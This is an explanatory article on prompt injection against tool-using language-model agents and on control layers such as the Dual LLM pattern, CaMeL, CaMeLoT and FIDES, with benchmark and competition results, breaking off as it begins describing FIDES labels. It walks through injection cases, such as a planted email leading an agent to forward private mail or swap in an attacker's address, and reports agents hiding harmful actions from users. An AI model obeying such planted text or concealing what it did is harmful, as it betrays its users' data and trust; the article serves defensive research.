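# Control layers outside the model as a defence against prompt injection: CaMeL and related designs

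## Prompt injection and the case for a layer outside the model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In the direct form, the attacker types them into the chat window. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants them in an email, a web page or a code repository that someone else's AI system later reads. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that he named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command.

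Prompt injection became more serious once developers gave models tools, which are outside functions that a model can call. An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop and allows to use tools to carry out a user's task. An agent that follows a planted instruction can forward private mail, transfer money or change code, whereas a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer.

Many defences try to make the model harder to mislead. Others assume that some planted instructions will get through, and put a *control layer* around the model, ordinary software that determines which tool calls run and with which data. One such design is CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind in which a model writes the plan as a program without access to any outside text.

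### The agent loop and how an injection enters it

A language model produces text and has no other way to affect the world. When a model "calls a tool", it outputs a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, and the program around the model chooses whether to execute that request. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual loop, which runs as follows:

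1. The program builds a conversation out of the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's task and a description of each available tool.
2. The program sends the whole conversation to the model as one string of text.
3. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the function and appends the result to the conversation.
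5. The program goes back to step 2 with the longer conversation, and the cycle continues until the model gives a final answer.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft illustrate the danger with an ordinary office task. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project's progress and send the summary to the user's manager. In a normal run, the model first requests a search of the mailbox. The program performs the search and appends the emails to the conversation. The model reads them, writes a summary and requests a second tool call to send it to the manager.

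Suppose that one of the emails comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to drop the task and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The program appends this email at step 4 like any other, and at step 2 of the next cycle the model reads it in the same string as the user's request. If the model complies, it requests a tool call that sends the private message to that address. A basic agent program runs every call the model requests, so the message goes out. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or access to the account, because the agent already has permission to read and send mail.

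The weakness lies in step 2. Willison attributes it to joining trusted and untrusted text in one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. He adds that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and treat the rest only as data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts this with conventional programs, which have separate channels for different inputs. Agent programs put separators between the parts of a conversation, but the model still processes the whole as a single sequence, and planted text can imitate the trusted parts.

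### What the attacker can write and observe

Security researchers begin from a threat model, a statement of whom they trust and what they assume the attacker can do. Costa and colleagues trust the user and everything the developer sets up: the language model, the system message and the tool descriptions. They also assume the attacker may know this setup, so no defence can depend on keeping it secret.

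The attacker can alter anything that a tool fetches from a source open to outsiders, such as an inbox or the public web. He cannot see what passes between the program and the model, but he can observe the effects of some tool calls. For example, he can read a message sent to his own address or find a visit to his website in its traffic records. The risks therefore differ from tool to tool. In the Microsoft team's examples, a search of a company database returns confidential, trustworthy data, while a web search returns public, untrustworthy data and may also leave a trace that outsiders can see.

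Besides stealing data, an attacker may want to misuse the agent's other powers or run up costs by making it take needless steps.

The boundaries of this threat model are partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues class the user's request and the system message as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They place training data and the reference databases that some agents consult in between, because most papers trust them but some attacks go through them. The threat model also excludes ordinary error. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread its user or make an unnecessary tool call even when nobody has tampered with the data, and the consequences may look much like those of an attack.

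### Defences that rely on the model's judgement

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they intervene. Some developers train the model further to rank the user's instructions above anything it finds in a document. Others change the model's input instead. A filter, often a second model, can strip suspicious instructions out of a tool result before the agent reads it. The program can also mark or encode untrusted text so that its origin stands out, a technique known as spotlighting, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. All these measures fit easily into an existing agent, but each depends on learned behaviour and none gives a firm guarantee.

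In the email example, a well-trained model will probably ignore the stranger's instruction, and a good filter will probably remove it. A control layer does not depend on judging the text. In the version that Costa and colleagues propose, software marks the stranger's email as untrusted when it arrives. While that email is in the model's context, the software blocks consequential actions, such as sending mail to an outside address, whether or not the instruction has misled the model. The drawback is that it would also block a legitimate request from the user to send the summary to a client outside the company.

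Willison argues against relying on the model because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If a filter catches 99% of known injections, attackers will look for the 1% it misses. Willison says that if websites had stopped SQL injection only 99% of the time, attackers would have overrun them at once.

The arithmetic partly supports his argument. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300.

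Repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed, but by less than if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The difference is probably because injections succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The success rate also rose more slowly than independent attempts would predict when the later Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with the safeguards on.

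This pattern helps somewhat when a defender has a single, well-protected task, but it helps less against an attacker who can send one email to thousands of people and profit from any agent that follows the injected instructions. However, Anthropic's own testers observe that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection and that real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking.

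A control layer can fail too, so Willison's argument also depends on it failing differently from a model. The layer's rules may be too loose, or its code may have a bug. But an engineer who finds such a fault can correct it, and the same attack then fails every time, whereas retraining a model only lowers the percentage of attacks that succeed.

### How well models resist injections in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government AI institutes and several developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as mail or shopping functions, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer screen. Each scenario had a harmless user task, one place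 where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action close to the user's task. In one scenario, an assistant was checking for urgent email, and the attacker had to get it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint that anything had gone wrong. Software checked the action, and a separate judge scored the reply. Participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents took the harmful action more often than these rates show, because attempts also had to meet the concealment condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those.

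Despite its 0.5% rate, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the models share a weakness, probably from the way they learn to follow instructions, and call for defences in the surrounding system as well as better training.

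They also warn against reading the rates as forecasts and treat them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information. However, the human participants may have missed some attacks that would have worked. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, on an internal copy of the competition's arena and reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

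Models have improved a good deal since then. In July 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its pre-release tests, which includes results on a Gray Swan benchmark from the first quarter of the year. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also tested its models against stronger attackers in three settings. For tests with extended reasoning switched on, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

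| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

This is the best evidence that training and filters may be enough. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes that view in its headline, but also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The fall from 31.5% to 3.70% between two successive models is large, and attackers had no success in 129 browser scenarios against a product close to its normal form.

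Several details make the result less decisive. The model was tested with two safeguards, one that inspects incoming tool results and one that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. The second acts where a control layer would, but it relies on a classifier, which can be wrong in the same way as the model it protects. No successes in 129 scenarios is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% of scenarios. In the coding test, the attacking system had trained on earlier models and had not adapted to Opus 5. Resistance in one setting also does not carry over to the next. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards.

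OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because they depend as much on the test as on the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-Red attacked it directly through chat, and 3.77% when the instructions arrived in outside content. The smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often than Sol on the indirect test, at 3.32% and 2.94%. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, describes the new model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol but gives no number.

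How much the remaining failures matter depends on what the agent does. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low failure rate is a real risk for agents that read thousands of outside messages a day. Costa and colleagues say that business systems, banking and medicine need guarantees that do not depend on the model's behaviour. For an assistant that can read but cannot send or delete anything, the resistance of a good 2026 model may well be adequate. Developers can also use both defences, since a control layer can go around a well-trained model as easily as around a weak one.

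### AgentDojo, the common yardstick

Researchers need a test that measures both safety and usefulness to compare control layers, and many use AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving the cheapest of the top-rated hotels in London. Each setting also has a set of attack goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attack goal in the same setting and hides the injection in data that the agent will come across during the task. The 2024 version had 27 attack goals, giving 629 pairs. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 35 goals in the version they used, giving 949 pairs.

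Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over the judge.

Papers usually report two scores, *utility* and *attack success rate*. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it once without an attack and once under attack, where a task counts only if the agent completes it without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the attacker's goal is fully met. Neither score means much without the other, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

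A model can also appear safe because it isn't capable enough to complete an attack. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, in part because weaker ones often could not carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. One attack in the travel tests required the agent to book an expensive hotel and send out the user's personal details. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two, and the benchmark counts a partly completed attack as a failure.

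The larger problem is that most evaluations run a fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to extend AgentDojo with attacks aimed at each new defence. Wang and colleagues found that defence papers still test mainly against hand-written templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey generate injections by automated search. The old attacks are also becoming less effective against new models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 was 0% with no added defence. They caution that this figure may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones. With recent models, AgentDojo is therefore a better measure of how much a control layer reduces task completion than of how much security it adds.

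## CaMeL: running a trusted plan over untrusted data

CaMeL builds on an older, simpler design that also uses two language models. The older design keeps planted instructions away from the model that has the tools, but planted data can still end up in a tool call. CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from.

### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) begins with rules for any model that reads text from outsiders. Such a model should have no tools that an attacker could misuse. If it also handles private data, it should not produce links or images, because the web address of an image can carry that data to whoever runs the site. Willison admitted that these rules exclude most of what people want from an assistant, such as reading an email and adding its action items to a to-do list.

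Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans the task and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted data. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted data but can't call tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, which he calls the controller, connects the two. It runs the tools, stores the results and gives the privileged model only the names under which the results are stored.

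For example, when a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller puts the text of the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the output as `$VAR2`, and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to display `$VAR2` on the user's screen. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has access to the tools.

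This works only if the privileged model never receives free text from the quarantined one. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and pass it on, since a category name cannot contain a planted instruction. Everything else the quarantined model writes stays untrusted, however many steps it goes through, because a planted instruction can make a model repeat that instruction in its output.

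Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also trusts whatever the user types, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text that contains an injection, the injection gets past both safeguards. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL has the same weakness. It proposes screening the user's message for suspicious text, which would bring back the kind of filter that a control layer is meant to make unnecessary.

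### The request to send Bob a document

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw that Willison had missed in the pattern. In their example, which Willison retells in his account of CaMeL, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan the task without seeing the notes. It plans to find them, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, then fetch the document and send it.

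If an attacker has planted text in the notes, that text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller stores the address under a name, like any other result. The privileged model cannot see the address, so it asks to send the document as planned. The assistant makes the same tool calls in the same order as in a normal run, but the document goes to the attacker.

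The Dual LLM pattern thus protects the *control flow*, meaning which tool calls the agent makes, in what order and under what conditions. It does not protect the *data flow*, meaning which values pass from one step into the arguments of another. Stricter isolation would not help, because the task requires a value from an untrusted file. The software that sends the email needs a record that the address came from the notes and a rule for handling addresses from that source.

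### From a request to a running program

In CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs, instead of issuing requests one at a time. It writes this program using the user's request and the tool descriptions. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which, according to Willison, DeepMind chose because current models already write Python well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that the restricted version leaves out constructs such as open-ended loops, which would make a program's possible paths hard to work out in advance.

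Because CaMeL fixes the program early, it has what Peters-Gill and colleagues call *control-flow integrity*, which means the run stays within a plan determined only by trusted information. The plan may contain conditions that depend on untrusted data, such as "if the email mentions a deadline, add it to the calendar". An attacker can then influence which branch the program takes, but cannot add a new one.

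An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It breaks the code into a tree of small operations, carries them out one by one and calls the tools itself. DeepMind wrote a new interpreter for CaMeL to keep the history of each value, which a standard Python interpreter discards once it has computed the value.

The program calls the quarantined model like a function, passing it a question, some untrusted text and the required answer format, such as an email address or a date. The interpreter accepts only an answer in that format, so it rejects a paragraph of instructions where the plan needs an address. The answer can still be wrong, because an attacker's address also has the right format.

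Willison notes that the design also helps privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails or files that the tools return. The quarantined model could be a small one running on the user's own computer, since extracting an address is easier than planning a task.

Every value in the program carries a *capability*, a tag that lists the value's sources and the readers who may see it. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the readers of a calendar entry are the user and the people invited. Parts of a single tool result can carry different tags. CaMeL can trust the entry's description if the user wrote it, but not if another guest did.

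*DAY14｜原來CaMeL沒被打穿？？* (jerry940917, 2026), a developer's blog post in Chinese about CaMeL's published code, lists four sources that the system trusts: the user, CaMeL itself, the assistant, and any tool that a developer has marked as trustworthy. CaMeL tags the output of all other tools as untrusted, and the tag passes to everything that the program derives from that output, including error messages.

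Programs written by a model often fail on the first try, and the model needs to know what went wrong. CaMeL sends the privileged model an error report after removing text that might come from an attacker. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, count this retry procedure among several places where CaMeL's tracking has gaps.

Just before a tool call runs, a *policy* allows or refuses it. A policy is a short, human-written Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns either permission or a refusal with a reason. For example, AgentDojo's simulated bank has a tool that changes the user's password. CaMeL's policy for this tool allows the call if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise, it returns a refusal with the reason that the password did not come from the user.

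### One program, line by line

For the request about Bob's document, the privileged model might write a program like this one, with simplified names:

```python
notes = find_file("notes of last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes, FileName)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, subject="Your document", attachment=document)
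```

Assume that the user shares the notes with Bob and Carol, who both attended the meeting, and the document with Bob only. The natural rule for a value made from several others is to keep all their sources and only the readers they have in common. The interpreter would then attach roughly these tags:

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notes` | file store | user, Bob, Carol |
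| 2 | `name` | file store, quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
| 3 | `address` | file store, quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
| 4 | `document` | file store, quarantined model (through `name`) | user, Bob |
| 5 | the subject line | user | anyone |

The subject line counts as coming from the user because the privileged model wrote it into the program before any outside text could have reached the model. The first four lines only read data, so they need no policy decision. For line 5, Willison describes a policy that allows an email to be sent only if the recipient is trusted. Because `address` comes from an untrusted source, the policy compares its value with the addresses that the user has approved in advance.

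**Known recipient.** The quarantined model returns Bob's usual address, which is on the user's list of known recipients. The policy allows the call, so the system sends the email without asking the user to confirm.

**Unknown recipient.** The notes contained a planted instruction, and `address` now holds the attacker's address, which is not on the list. The interpreter stops before sending and asks the user to approve the message. It would do the same if Bob had changed his address the week before, because the policy cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate new address. The user then decides whether the message is sent, and people who face many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

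A policy can also use the list of readers. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids sending private data to anyone not already allowed to read it. That rule rejects the attacker's address without asking the user, because the attacker is not one of the document's readers. It also blocks an attack that the list of approved addresses would miss. The value of `name` also came from the notes, so a planted instruction could make the program fetch a salary file and try to send it to Bob, whose address is approved but who is not one of the file's readers. The attacker can still make the program send Bob the wrong document, but only one he is already allowed to read.

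The protection therefore depends on which arguments the policy examines. Garby and colleagues rebuilt another example from DeepMind's paper, in which the user wants to send a meeting reminder and planted text is meant to turn it into a cancellation. An ordinary agent loop using GPT-4o sent the cancellation. In the CaMeL-style version, the model wrote the reminder into the program before opening the mailbox, and the correct message went out.

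The policy in that version requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient, so it would not stop the reminder from going to a stranger. Willison's policy would instead let falsified text through if the recipient was known. A developer who wants both protections has to write both conditions, and some legitimate emails will satisfy neither.

### The order of the policy checks

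The interpreter attaches tags throughout the run, whereas the policy engine acts only when the program calls a tool. jerry940917 quotes the function that makes the decision. It goes through four checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. If the tool is on a list of tools without side effects, such as a search of the calendar, the engine allows the call.
2. If the call depends on a value that is not public, the engine refuses it. This check concerns the program's conditions rather than the arguments.
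3. If a policy exists for this tool, the engine runs it and adopts its answer.
4. If no policy matches the tool's name, the engine refuses the call.

The opening check lets poisoned content enter the program freely, but reading a planted instruction does no harm as long as nothing leaves the system. Developers need to choose the list of harmless tools carefully. A web search changes nothing for the user, but it can leave a trace that outsiders can see, so putting it on the list creates a way for private data to leak.

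Garby and colleagues illustrate CaMeL's dependency check with a program that sends an email only if the user's bank balance exceeds a certain amount. Even if the email contains nothing private and its recipient is harmless, its arrival would reveal something about the balance, so CaMeL refuses to send it. They also found a way to structure such a program so that CaMeL does not record the dependency.

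Refusal by default protects against a developer forgetting to write a policy. If a developer adds a tool for deleting files and writes no policy for it, the agent cannot use it. The drawback is that every tool with side effects needs a policy before the agent can use it.

Tallam and Miller describe a stricter system that by default rejects any call whose arguments contain untrusted data. The code that jerry940917 quotes has no such general rule, and each tool's policy determines how untrusted arguments are handled. This fits better with Willison's example, in which an extracted address can pass if the user knows it.

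### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check each call separately, just before it runs, so they cannot express some sensible rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give examples from a security operations centre, where analysts respond to alerts about possible break-ins. One rule there might require the agent to resolve every ticket it opens or pass it to the incident response team. The agent would break this rule by failing to make a call, so checking individual calls cannot detect the violation.

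Checking each step only when the program reaches it also wastes work. If disconnecting a computer from the network requires approval and the plan has no step to obtain it, CaMeL detects the omission only at the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation with many calls to tools and models.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, adds a stage between the writing of the program and its execution. It uses *model checking*, a technique in which software explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a rule holds in all of them. The stage works as follows:

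1. CaMeLoT parses the program and divides it into four kinds of region: tool calls, assignments, conditions and loops.
2. It turns these into a finite-state model, a map of the points that a run can reach and the steps between them. A condition becomes a fork. A loop becomes a free choice, after each round, between another round and leaving.
3. It marks each point with facts that the rules may mention, such as which tool the program calls there, which tools it has called before and whether each argument is trustworthy.
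4. A program called nuXmv, the model checker, tests the map against the rules.
5. If every rule holds, CaMeL runs the program with its usual policies. If one fails, nuXmv returns a *counterexample*, a specific run that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model in ordinary language and asks for a corrected program.
6. The new program goes through the same check, until one passes or a limit on the number of attempts is reached.

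The rules are formulas in *computation tree logic*, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. A means "on every possible run" and E means "on some possible run". G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". AG followed by a condition means that the condition holds at every step of every possible run, and AF means that every possible run eventually meets the condition.

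One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues work through concerns direct messages:

AG (call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

The rule requires the recipient of any direct message the program sends to come from a trusted source. The sample program reads the messages in a Slack channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a direct message to that address. The map of this program has five points in a row: the start, the three calls and the end.

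To decide whether the recipient is trustworthy, CaMeLoT ranks the possible origins of a value from most to least trusted: text that the privileged model wrote into the program, material from the user's request, the output of outside tools, and the output of the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the lowest rank among them. The address comes from the quarantined model, so CaMeLoT marks it, and therefore the message's recipient, as tainted. At the fourth point on the map, the program sends a direct message to a tainted recipient. This breaks the rule, so nuXmv returns the path from the start to that point.

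The privileged model can safely read this feedback because no tool has run yet, so the counterexample contains no outside text. In this example, though, rewriting the program probably won't help. Bob's address exists only in the channel, and any program that looks it up there will break the rule, so the user would have to supply it. Repair is more promising when the plan is missing a step. For example, if the plan disconnects a computer without approval and a tool for requesting approval exists, the privileged model can add the request.

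Nikolaou and colleagues first measured how much of CaMeL's protection they could apply before the run. CaMeLoT fully reproduced the trust conditions of 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts unknown before the run. The lists of readers do too, so CaMeLoT leaves them to CaMeL.

They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks. In 22 tasks, the program did not do what the user had asked under either system. On the other 75, the two systems agreed on 59 plans, accepting 42 and blocking 17. CaMeLoT accepted nine plans that CaMeL stopped during the run, mostly because of information such as who could read a file. CaMeL accepted seven that CaMeLoT blocked.

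Blocks of this last kind probably occur because CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted whenever it cannot determine in advance whether the value is safe. When the two systems work together, a plan has to satisfy both. If these results carried over to the combined system, completed tasks would fall from CaMeL's 49 to 42. The experiment used plan repair only to replace unsupported code, and full repair might recover some of the lost tasks.

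Another experiment tested rules that cover more than a single call. The researchers wrote one safe plan for the security operations centre and seven unsafe variants, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL that only tracked tainted data caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues say they expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express.

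Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote four plans from requests designed to produce bad ones. CaMeLoT rejected all four, while CaMeL rejected none. In one request, the user said that time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. No attacker was involved in that request, so CaMeLoT's check was enforcing the organisation's procedures against its own staff.

A plan can satisfy every security rule and still leave out what the user wanted. CaMeLoT therefore has an optional stage that derives rules from the request. A model reads the request and fills in one or more of ten fixed forms, such as "tool B may run only after tool A". Ordinary code then checks that the tools exist and translates each form into a formula. The forms prevent malformed rules. When models wrote the formulas directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced a fully valid set for only 12 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so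 for 96.

The meaning of a request is harder to capture than the syntax of a rule. Using the forms, Haiku identified exactly the right set of actions with side effects in 85 of the 97 tasks. In the other 12, the checker might reject a good plan or accept an incomplete one. In 20 test cases the researchers wrote themselves, the derived rules accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one.

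These experiments show that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules, and some of them earlier, but none of the experiments measures resistance to a live prompt injection. CaMeLoT's security against attackers during a run still comes from CaMeL.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo in later papers

Garby and colleagues provide the most informative test because they ran CaMeL with and without its policies. Without policies, CaMeL still has its two models and its fixed program, but no rule blocks a tool call. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and nine attack goals, and repeated each run three times with two different models. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, and the table excludes them.

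| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

With the policies off, attackers succeeded in five of 622 runs, or 0.8%. The fixed program therefore provided most of the protection. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, for example, the program contains no call to make a payment, so a planted request for one has no effect.

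Two of the five successful attacks came in this supposedly easy group, both on a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every tool. The program was still fixed in advance, but the untrusted text in the file determined which tools it called. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, including those on this task.

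Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The attack success rate was 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL and 12.9% with no defence. Both sets of figures probably overstate somewhat how well a fixed program protects an agent, because most of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, and a fixed program handles those attacks best. An attacker who knew that the target used CaMeL would do better to falsify the data that the program already passes to its tools, and only the policies can help against that.

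Garby and colleagues report that DeepMind's evaluation of CaMeL recorded two successful injections. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a document, which the attacker had changed. DeepMind considered this outside the threat model because the user had deliberately given the document that authority. The other was an artefact of the scoring, because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and AgentDojo counted the attacker's text in the quotation as a success.

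*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly written attacks because none of the original attacks it selected worked against its base model, even without a defence. The new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL, and 7.5% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injections. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor.

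All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. CaMeL and the filter would then differ by only two successful attacks (one against three), too few to rank them on security. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance.

The model that writes the program also affects the results. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks rather than replaying a fixed set, tested CaMeL and another control layer, DRIFT, with models from several developers. Attack success rates were mostly in the low single digits, while task completion rates ranged from about a quarter to about two thirds. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, but the source they cite is an unrelated paper on data poisoning.

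In AgentDojo's raw output, the "security" score is the share of attacks that succeeded, so zero is the best result. jerry940917 first read it as the share of attacks that CaMeL had stopped, and concluded that the defence had collapsed. In his small trial, none of the nine banking attacks succeeded, but the user's task also failed, because the program stopped with an error when the quarantined model's output indicated that it lacked the necessary information.

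CaMeL's recurring weakness in these tests is that it leaves tasks unfinished, and the comparison by Nikolaou and colleagues helps explain why. When they ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5 with policies on and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks: 28 of 40 in the office workspace, 9 of 20 in travel, 6 of 16 in banking and 6 of 21 in Slack. The banking rate, 37.5%, matches what Garby and colleagues found with two other models.

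Of the 48 tasks that CaMeL did not complete, 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect better planning models to reduce that number. CaMeL's policies blocked the other 26, although no attacker was present. A better planner may find a way to complete some of these that the policies allow, but a task that requires an untrusted value in a protected argument can proceed only if the policy changes or the user approves.

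## Tracking labels when the agent plans step by step

CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole program before seeing any data. Most agents choose each tool call after reading the result of the last one. This lets them adapt when a search finds nothing or a file has an unexpected name, but it also means that the planning model reads untrusted text.

*Information-flow control*, an older technique from computer security, can limit what a step-by-step agent does. Software attaches a *label* to every piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a tool runs. CaMeL's tags do much the same, but they follow values through a program in which every operation is visible. In a step-by-step agent, the labels have to pass through the language model. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in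 2025, tracks labels in this kind of agent.

### Labels, their order and the join

A FIDES label has two parts. The *integrity* part marks data as untrusted if an attacker may have influenced it, and as trusted otherwise. The *confidentiality* part is the set of people who may read the data.

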